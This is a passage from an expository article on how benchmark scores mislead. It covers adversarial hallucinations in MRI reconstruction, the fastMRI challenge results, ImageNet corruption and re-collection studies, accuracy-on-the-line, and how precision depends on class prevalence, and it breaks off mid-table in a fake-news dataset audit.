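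Darestani and colleagues compared two trained networks, U-Net and VarNet, with a compressed-sensing method and a network that needs no training. On ten knee scans, every method was vulnerable to changes designed for it. Changes designed for U-Net had a fairly mild effect on compressed sensing, as in the 2020 study, but changes designed for compressed sensing also had only a mild effect on U-Net. Both sets of findings can therefore be correct, but they don't show which method is most robust, because a search may find the worst change for one method and miss it for another.

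The choice of baseline thus explains much of the disagreement, and training may explain more. Genzel and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits with and without random noise in the measurements. When it was trained without random noise, its error rose sharply once the harmful noise reached about 15% of the signal's strength. They point out that developers of medical networks can easily make the mistake of training without noise. Both parts of a typical training pair come from the same scan, so the reduced measurements agree exactly with the reference image, including its noise, and the network is never trained on a mismatch.

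They suspected that the networks in the 2020 study had trained without noise. But AUTOMAP was trained on measurements with added noise and still failed, so training with noise does not always prevent failure.

The two sides also emphasize different risks. Antun and colleagues argue that patient movement, unusual anatomy and equipment faults could combine into a harmful change. They found that Deep MRI still produced false structures when they added random noise to the harmful change, so the change need not be exact to cause them. They infer that such changes have some probability of occurring, but say it may be very difficult to estimate. Genzel and colleagues consider random noise more realistic than such changes, because nobody is deliberately trying to disrupt the scan.

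Darestani and colleagues tested how methods handled realistic changes in the scans, such as moving from one hospital's knee scans to another's or from brains to knees. All the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy, including compressed sensing, whose settings engineers had tuned on the original scans. The method with the best average on familiar scans was usually still the best on unfamiliar ones. In these tests, the networks had better average scores than compressed sensing and also reproduced small signs of disease better.

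But reconstructions with similar total error can carry different risks. On the knee scans in the study by Genzel and colleagues, strong harmful noise made total-variation minimization blur fine detail, and a doctor can see that blurring. The networks' images stayed sharp but contained tiny false vessels in the fat around the joint. The central region, which matters most for diagnosis, was largely unaffected.

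Later work has not ended the dispute. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) partly reconciles the two sides in theory, showing that networks often can't reach very high accuracy with even slight noise but can be robust when noise is strong. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that imperceptible changes made both U-Net and VarNet invent structures, and concludes that ordinary noise could easily do the same. A deliberate search for harmful changes can't establish the conclusion about ordinary noise, because it doesn't measure how often such changes arise by chance. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* recommends similar caution with learned and conventional methods of speeding up a scan.

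### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

Invented structures also appeared in a competition where nobody had altered the scans to cause them. The fastMRI project, run by Facebook's AI laboratory and the NYU School of Medicine, gave teams thousands of brain scans for training and held back 894 for evaluation. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) describe the outcome in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*.

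Eight groups submitted 19 entries in three tracks. Two tracks used scans from Siemens machines, one with a quarter of the measurements and the other with an eighth. The third, called Transfer, used a quarter of the measurements from GE and Philips machines, and teams were not allowed to train on scans from those machines.

The organizers ranked the entries by average SSIM and sent the top three in each track to six radiologists, who did not know which team had produced which image. For six cases per track, the radiologists ranked the entries by how well each showed the disease or injury, using the complete scan as a reference.

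SSIM predicted the winners well. AIRS Medical had both the highest average SSIM and the radiologists' best average rank in all three tracks. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best rating. PSNR gave a similar result.

The radiologists reversed the SSIM order of second and third place in both Siemens tracks. With a quarter of the measurements, ATB's SSIM was 0.960 and Neurospin's was 0.959, but the radiologists gave Neurospin the better average rank, 1.94 against 2.22. They often disagreed with each other about such close entries, so this reversal is weak evidence against SSIM.

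A high SSIM was much less informative about whether an image was safe to use. Muckley and colleagues show three high-scoring images with invented features:

- Neurospin's entry contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the measurements.
- ATB's entry contained a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid.
- ResoNNance's entry contained a false vessel or sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface.

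Some programs also turned an abnormality into something resembling normal anatomy, which could hide the very thing the doctor was looking for.

SSIM also did not show where image quality became unacceptable. AIRS Medical's average SSIM fell only from 0.964 with a quarter of the measurements to 0.952 with an eighth, but several radiologists said that none of the images made from an eighth of the measurements would be acceptable, and neither would those in the Transfer track.

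Meanwhile, irrelevant differences could change SSIM a great deal. A team called HungryGrads made the empty air around the head almost perfectly black, while the reference images had noise there. This lowered its SSIM by about 0.3, which is 25 times the drop between AIRS Medical's two averages. In the previous year's challenge, one team had used a separate program to put the background noise back in. (HungryGrads would not have reached the final even if the organizers had ignored the background.)

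The average score in the Transfer track also hid a weakness in the winning entry. AIRS Medical had an average SSIM of 0.940, ahead of MRRecon's 0.930. But on T1 scans without contrast dye, one of four scan types in the track, AIRS Medical scored 0.902 and MRRecon 0.946. Only 40 of the track's 329 scans were of this type, so they had little effect on the average. The radiologists couldn't have noticed the problem either, because none of the cases they saw was of this type.

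### Comparing scans patch by patch

Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic way to measure invented structures. One idea is to search a collection of scans for different images that would produce the same measurements, since a program could mistake one for another. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) tested this idea with a U-Net and fastMRI brain scans. The network could reproduce the details that distinguished one scan from another, so the scans' measurements must have differed by more than noise. The search therefore can't predict or detect hallucinations.

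Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration compare a reconstruction with a complete scan instead. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe their method in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*. The abbreviation stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation. A program cuts both images into matching patches, so that a well-reconstructed background can't outweigh a local error. It then splits each patch into frequencies, from coarse to fine, and calculates how well the two patches agree at each frequency q:

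FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the frequency values of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers a ring of values with about the same frequency. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none.

Agreement is normally high at coarse frequencies, which survive in the reduced measurements, and low at the finest, which are mostly noise. The program finds the frequency at which agreement first falls below a threshold, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI. If that frequency is too coarse, it flags the patch as a possible hallucination.

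To decide what is too coarse, Kc and colleagues marked hallucinations on five CT images with advice from a medical officer. They set the threshold just above the highest crossing frequency among the marked patches, so that the program would flag all of them. They then lowered it slightly, to about a third of the highest frequency the image can contain. They had no expert markings for MRI, so they chose the settings whose flags best matched an error map calculated by the method of Bhadra and colleagues.

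The table gives results for two tasks. The CT programs enlarged images to four times their width and height and were tested on images from one patient. The MRI programs worked on four brain scans of children.

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, bicubic interpolation | 33.85 dB | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| CT, SRGAN | 36.74 dB | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| CT, SR-WGAN | 39.93 dB | 0.970 | 4.2% |
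| MRI, all measurements | 30.54 dB | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| MRI, half, no correction | 29.23 dB | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| MRI, a third, no correction | 27.67 dB | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third, U-Net | 28.18 dB | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| MRI, a third, total variation | 28.13 dB | 0.93 | 21.4% |

Kc and colleagues conclude that PSNR and SSIM are inconsistent with the hallucinations they found. SR-WGAN is the clearest case. Its PSNR is over 3 dB higher than SRGAN's, but the program flagged slightly more of SR-WGAN's patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that the extra flags may be false alarms.

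For MRI, PSNR ranks the five methods in almost the same order as the share of flagged patches does. The only exception is U-Net and total variation, which differ by a single flagged patch. The scores are misleading mainly about the size of the differences. Between the complete scan and U-Net's reconstruction, SSIM falls by only about 0.03, while the share of flagged patches rises from 1% to 22%.

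The older method had about as many flagged patches as the network, which also fits the replies to the 2020 study. U-Net had trained only on adults, so it might have done better on adult scans.

sFRC flags lost structures as well as false ones, so bicubic interpolation, which blurs, had by far the most flags in the CT test. With photographs, by contrast, blurred images do better on the hallucination scores. The confirmed errors in the reconstructed scans included two loops of bowel where the patient had one, a missing groove in the brain, and fat that looked like air. The last could seriously mislead a radiologist, who is trained to look for small amounts of air in unexpected places.

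The share of patches flagged also depends on the settings. At a threshold of 0.33, the method flagged no patches in the output of a leading program for CT with few X-ray angles. At 0.50, with smaller patches, it flagged several, and a medical officer confirmed errors in them. Patches that are too large dilute a local error, and very small ones cause false alarms. The method also missed some hallucinations visible in the CT images, though it often caught them in a neighbouring slice.

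The five CT images used for tuning came from the same patient as the test images, so the method may work less well on other patients. Like the hallucination scores for photographs, the method also requires a true reference, so a hospital that has made only a fast scan can't use it to check the result.

Nobody has yet measured how many of the flags are correct across a large set of scans. Images with known errors would make that easier. *HalluGen* (2025) provides some, made by using a program to insert one to three false patches into reconstructions of 1,450 brain slices and recording where each patch was.

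## Image classifiers on re-collected, blurred and noisy photographs

An image classifier is simpler to score than a reconstructed scan, because its answer either matches the label or doesn't. The best-known such score is accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet became famous when the neural network AlexNet beat the best method based on hand-designed features by nearly 9% in its competition, as Dodge and Karam (2016) recount in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*.

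John Miller (2022) writes in the thesis *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that ImageNet results set off a decade of research and massive industrial investment in deep learning. The best top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's first guess, rose from 63% in 2012 to 91% in 2022. The older rule allowed five guesses.

Most researchers developed and tested their networks on the same 50,000 validation photographs. Miller's thesis separates two questions about the resulting scores. Statistical validity is whether a score holds for new examples of the same kind, after years of tuning on the same test set. External validity is whether it holds for other kinds of examples, such as blurred or noisy photographs.

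### Blur, noise and compression

To test external validity, Dodge and Karam distorted 10,000 of the validation photographs, ten from each category, and ran four networks on them. Even moderate blur greatly reduced the accuracy of all four. One network recognized a Persian cat in the original photograph but called it a toy poodle after a little blurring and a chow-chow after a little noise. With very strong noise (a standard deviation of 90 on the 0–255 scale), average accuracy fell below 20%. Dodge and Karam judged that people could still recognize these pictures easily, though they didn't test anyone.

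Compression did much less harm. Accuracy barely changed until the JPEG quality setting fell below 10 out of 100, or until compression with the newer JPEG2000 format brought the PSNR below 30 dB. Dodge and Karam suggest that blur is worse because it removes texture, which the networks may rely on to tell categories apart. Of the four networks, VGG-16 did best with every kind and level of damage, though all four were brittle.

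*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three standard networks on pictures with 12 kinds of distortion. In a laboratory, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Over 82,880 trials, people and networks did about equally well on minor colour changes. People did better on every other distortion, by a wide margin for blur, rotation and noise. One network, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture with strong noise as a bottle.

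Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network easily beat people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to a person. Networks trained on eight kinds of image at once still got only 11% to 14% right on a kind of noise left out of training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got over 70%.

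Given these results, a high score on noisy data may apply only to that kind of noise if the test noise resembles the training noise. A milder form of this problem had appeared in speech recognition on Aurora-2, where a method that helped with familiar noises increased errors in unfamiliar ones.

### ImageNet-C and the corruption score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made such tests comparable. Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include snow, frost, fog, JPEG compression, three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on them, and Geirhos and colleagues' networks illustrate why.

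Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score for each one is relative to AlexNet. If E is a network's error rate at severity s, then

corruption error = Σ E(s) / Σ E_AlexNet(s)

with both sums over the five severities. The mean of the 15 results is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A second version measures how much a network loses when the picture deteriorates:

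relative corruption error = Σ [E(s) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

A network can do better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on relative corruption error. Suppose AlexNet gets 44% of clean pictures wrong and 80% of foggy ones, averaged over the severities, while a newer network gets 24% and 62% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is 62 / 80 ≈ 78%, a clear improvement. Its relative corruption error is (62 − 24) / (80 − 44) ≈ 106%, because fog raises its error rate by 38 points, slightly more than the 36 points for AlexNet.

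The real results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, are almost the same, with an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks from AlexNet to ResNet made fewer errors on damaged pictures mainly because they made fewer errors on all pictures.

| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% |
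| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% |

Ranking the classifiers by their error on clean pictures roughly predicts their ranking on damaged ones, but three neighbouring pairs are reversed. Someone who used clean error to choose between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 for an outdoor camera would have picked the one that does worse on damaged pictures. Changing the training data also made a difference. When researchers added artificially repainted pictures to ResNet-50's training set, to make it rely less on texture, its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 69.3%.

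The mCE is itself an average that weights 15 types of corruption equally, although some are more common than others. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness changes and 89% for frosted-glass blur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured brittleness in a way that doesn't depend on the correct label. They gradually changed the size of a picture over a series of frames and counted how often the network changed its answer. ResNet-18 did so in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames.

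### Corruption tests for recent models

ImageNet-C is less informative about models trained on pictures from the whole web. *LAION-C* (2025) explains that earlier tests of this kind contain pictures designed to differ from ImageNet. A web-scale collection probably includes many foggy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on one may do well because it has already seen similar damage.

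Noise still lowers the accuracy of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and captions from the web. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that accuracy drops visibly from the third of five severity levels for Gaussian noise, and from the fourth for shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light. The benchmark leaves out the fifth level because the damage often hides the object. Errors on such pictures are poor evidence of brittleness, since a person might not recognize the object either.

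*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the corruption score (mCE) to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and covers 49 kinds of damage. The lowest mCE was 62.9% on the MMBench question set, from Qwen3-VL-30B, and 85.0% on MMMU-Pro, from InternVL3.5-14B. These figures can't be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7%, because the task and the reference model are different.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, models with high accuracy on undamaged images tended to have a low mean corruption error (mCE), but a score based on how much accuracy each model lost ranked them differently. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another benchmark in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. The results may differ partly because the benchmarks define robustness differently, as the two corruption scores do.

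### A new ImageNet test made the old way

Networks also lost accuracy on ordinary, undistorted photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 candidates for a category and selected the ones that belonged to it.

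A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Recht and colleagues mixed original validation photographs into the grids to measure their selection frequencies. They then chose ten new photographs per category with similar frequencies, 10,000 in all. The table shows some of the models they tested.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
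| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 (with batch normalization) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. The best network's accuracy under the five-guess rule fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the winning scores of 2013 and 2014 and amounts to a loss of about five years of progress.

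Chance can't explain so large a drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is at most about one point. Recht and colleagues also doubted that years of tuning on the old test were to blame. If they were, later networks should have lost more, because they had been through more rounds of tuning. They lost slightly less, with each extra point on the old test corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new one. This doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that produced the same drop in every model. Miller's thesis also reports no sign of overfitting in a similar experiment with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, after more than five years of heavy use.

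The remaining explanation is that the photographs differ. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same candidate photographs to see how much the selection matters.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

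All three sets have correct labels and come from one source, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points across them, about as much as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks after AlexNet. An accuracy of 80% on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how the photographs were filtered.

However, selection frequency doesn't explain why the matched set was harder than the original photographs. The originals had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the matched set should have been slightly easier. Recht and colleagues could not identify the cause.

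In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. People did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for the networks as on the old ones, so the networks were brittle compared with people.

### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking was part of a wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on a standard test against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that the line explains.

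| Standard test | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| The same | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

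In the satellite result, the shifted score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst, so a standard test score predicted a subgroup result years later. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training a network for longer or on more pictures from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

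The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy) + v

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. On this scale, a straight line fits Recht and colleagues' figures closely. The line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 has slope u ≈ 0.95 and intercept v ≈ −0.31. It predicts accuracies on the rebuilt test of 62.3% for VGG-19 and 72.6% for PNASNet, and the real figures are 61.9% and 72.2%.

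Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Every picture has a difficulty τ, every network has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a network's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On a probit scale, accuracy on any such test then rises linearly with skill, so the networks' accuracies on two tests also fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. The model assumes that all networks find the same pictures hard, so a more skilled network is more likely to classify any given picture correctly and has higher expected accuracy on any group of pictures.

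### What the line licenses

Where a line holds, a buyer can choose the model with the highest standard accuracy and expect it to be among the best on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues often found lines relating accuracy on the same standard test to accuracy on several related shifts, so a line for one shift is some evidence of a line for similar shifts. These results are a strong defence of average scores because they cover thousands of models and include shifts from real applications.

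The line also gives researchers a fair baseline for new training methods, because a model's height above it is the model's effective robustness.

Accuracy can fall even when the scores follow a straight line. PNASNet's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and nobody could have calculated that drop without testing at least a few models on new labelled photographs. A hospital that needs 80% accuracy can't be sure of getting it by choosing the best available model.

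An R² of 0.996 also does not establish which of two closely matched models is better. It is so high partly because the models range from very poor to very good. NASNet-A rose from fourth to first on the rebuilt test, where its rounded accuracy was the same as the previous leader's.

The line also applies mainly to models trained on the same data. Networks trained only on ImageNet formed a different line when Miller and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version. Whisper's lead over a recognizer with the same LibriSpeech score is a similar case from speech, since Whisper was trained on web audio. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should not work only on standard accuracy.

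### Shifts without a reliable line

For some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on new data. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently, and models have to detect breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so it wasn't just luck in training.

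Noise can also weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on clean and altered pictures. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, and models with similar accuracy on clean pictures can differ greatly in how much it affects them. With this noise on CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together as they do in photographs.

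In theory, models that are more accurate on the original data can even do worse than less accurate ones after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) checked whether noise has this effect on speech recognizers. They trained 40 recognizers of different designs and sizes to identify 35 spoken commands, then tested them on clean recordings and on noisy ones with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB.

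Recognizers that were more accurate on clean speech still tended to be more accurate in noise. R² was 0.71 for recognizers trained on clean speech and above 0.87 for those trained with noise. The relationship was clear among the thirty best recognizers but broke down among the weakest. Clean accuracy was therefore a fairly good guide to which recognizer to use in noise, but it did not predict well how often that recognizer would fail. The table gives the best error rates for each kind of training. HuBERT is a network that has already learned general features of speech from other recordings.

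| Training | Clean commands | Noises used in training | Noise from another collection | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.7% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| Noisy speech | 2.1% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Noisy speech, with HuBERT features | 1.5% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 2.0% |

Training with noise cut errors on clean and noisy commands but nearly doubled them on Common Voice, which has different speakers and recording conditions. A developer who tested only on clean and noisy commands would have missed this. The HuBERT features removed the problem, but they also made the line almost disappear, because all the recognizers became similarly accurate and there was little variation left to predict.

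### A trend that reverses within the data

A linear trend that holds for a whole test set can also fail for most of the people in it. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each test and ran them on data from a new setting. They then used a program called OODSelect to search the new data for a subset on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse.

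For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on the standard test and on the new X-rays was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, it was −0.60. The program also found subsets with negative correlations in cancer images, online comments and animal photographs. The percentages in Ghassemi's statement are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, from 6% for a test on sketches to about 75% for the X-rays. In these subsets, models that do better on the standard test tend to do worse, but the best model on that test doesn't necessarily come last, so the measurements don't fully support the statement.

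It may seem impossible for a trend to reverse in three-quarters of the data and still be strongly positive overall. A hypothetical example with two models shows how it happens:

| | Accuracy for 75% of patients | Accuracy for the other 25% | Accuracy for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Model B | 82% | 70% | 79.0% |

Model A is worse for most patients but has the higher average, because its lead in the small group is so large. (In Simpson's paradox, a trend can reverse in every group at once, but only if the groups have different weights in the things being compared. Here both models face the same patients.)

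The example also shows the limits of a correlation as evidence of harm. Choosing A lowers accuracy by only two points for most patients and raises it by twenty for the rest. A correlation of −0.60 doesn't show whether the losses on the X-rays were this small or much larger.

Searching for bad subsets can mislead, because whenever two models disagree, someone can collect the cases that the weaker one happened to get right. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by finding each subset with one group of models and measuring the correlation with other models. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so hard or mislabelled pictures alone don't explain the reversal. But the final check used the same X-rays as the search, so it doesn't show whether the next 70,000 patients would include a similar group.

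Using the result also requires knowing which patients are affected. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and on those with an enlarged central chest. But one label for pleural conditions applied to 68% of the reversed subset and 61% of all X-rays, so it is little help in identifying who is at risk. The reversed subset is easier to describe for the animal photographs. It included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the remaining photographs looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

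A likely cause is that some models learn a shortcut. In MIT EECS's example, one hospital's X-rays have an irrelevant marking that often appears with a disease. A model that relies on the marking scores well there but can miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. A model that relies on the anatomy may score lower at the first hospital and higher at the second. Different pictures are then hard for the two models, which contradicts the assumption behind the straight line.

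Researchers still disagree about how common this is. In the first version of the study, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive trend is "often" a product of pooling different examples, but they changed this to "can be" in the conference version. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the test sets are at fault because many popular ones leave out the shifts in which a shortcut does harm.

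The choice of models can also hide reversals, according to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2022). ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, meaning data like and unlike the training data. The best model for shifted data sometimes has a lower standard score than other models, so researchers who keep only the models with the highest standard scores discard it before testing it on shifted data.

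## Precision and recall when the share of positive cases changes

The image classifiers lost accuracy because the pictures they received had changed. A detector's precision can fall just as far if the thing it looks for becomes rarer, even when the positive and negative examples are each of the same kind as before. This also lowers the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

### From library searches to F1

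Precision and recall became standard through tests of library indexes. In the 1950s and 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, put the same questions to several indexing systems and checked which relevant papers each one found. The second experiment used 1,400 papers and a record of which were relevant to each question. For any one question, almost all of the papers were irrelevant, and precision and recall give no credit for leaving those out. Cleverdon also thought the searcher's effort and waiting time were worth measuring, but later researchers mostly reported precision and recall.

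The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992 as an offshoot of the common task method, used hundreds of thousands of documents, too many to check against every question. Assessors read only the documents that the competing systems had ranked near the top and counted the rest as irrelevant, so measured recall ignored relevant documents that every system had missed. TREC also popularized average precision, which takes the precision at each relevant document's place in a ranked list, counts zero for those the system missed, and averages the results. These scores were then averaged over all the questions to give one number per system, which did not show which questions the system had failed on.

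In the Message Understanding Conferences of the same period, programs read news reports and filled in forms about the events, such as who had attacked whom. The organizers scored the forms by recall and precision, but two scores don't always produce a ranking. In 1992 they adopted a combined score based on C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979):

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

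A β above 1 gives recall more weight, and a β below 1 favours precision. F1 is the version with β = 1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers who report only F1 fix the balance between precision and recall without considering how much a miss or a false alarm matters to the user. F1 also doesn't show which of these errors a system makes. McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, calculated precision and recall for single words in telephone speech. Their recognizer caught every "trial" but was wrong 31% of the times it wrote that word. It missed 41% of the occurrences of "university" but was right whenever it wrote that word. The F1 scores, 0.82 and 0.74, are fairly close although the errors are opposite. The difference would matter a great deal to someone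 who wanted a keyword to set off an alarm.

### How precision depends on the share of positives

Suppose a detector examines N cases, of which a share p are positive. Its recall is r, so it correctly flags r × pN of them. Its false-positive rate f is the share of negative cases that it flags by mistake, which adds f × (1 − p)N false alarms. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

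A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones among 10,000 cases if half of them were positive. If only 2% were positive, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones. The table adds two more examples.

| Share of positives | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.92 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 0.77 | 94.5% |
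| 2% | 26.9% | 0.41 | 94.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.03 | 95.0% |

The detector is the same in every row. Accuracy even rises slightly, because the detector does better on negatives and they become more common.

Another form of the formula gives the number of correct alarms for each false one:

correct alarms / false alarms = p / (1 − p) × r / f

Here r / f is 18. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the detector raises 18 correct alarms for each false one. With 2% positives, it raises 18 correct alarms for every 49 false ones. To restore the 18-to-1 ratio without losing recall, its developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

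Test sets often contain a much larger share of positives than real life does, because measuring recall requires enough of them. Precision on such a set is correct for that set but far too high for most users. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one class only, so they stay the same if only the share of positives changes. If a developer publishes both, buyers can calculate precision for their own share of positives. In practice, the cases themselves often change too, so both rates may differ from the published ones and the calculated precision may be wrong.

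### A fake-news test with 99% accuracy

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of change. Verma audited a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles, on which classifiers routinely score about 99%. The real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore score well by recognizing the source, without judging whether the article is true.

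Some of the shortcuts were obvious. Each article has a subject label, and no label occurs in both classes, so a classifier that saw only the label got a perfect score. The name Reuters appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

Removing these shortcuts made surprisingly little difference. The F1 of a simple text-only classifier fell from 0.994 to 0.981 after Verma took out the agency's name and the duplicates. The remaining cues were largely house style. Reuters reports attribute statements with "said" and name the day of the week, while the websites mention videos and featured images. F1 was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 words the classifier relied on most.

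Verma then split the cleaned collection in three ways and picked the best of four simple classifiers. The random split mixes all the articles. The topic split uses different subject labels for training and testing. For example, the real articles are about politics in training and world news in testing. The time split trains on older articles and tests on newer ones. The false-positive rates in the table follow from the other figures.

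| Split | Fake articles in test | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 with 46% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
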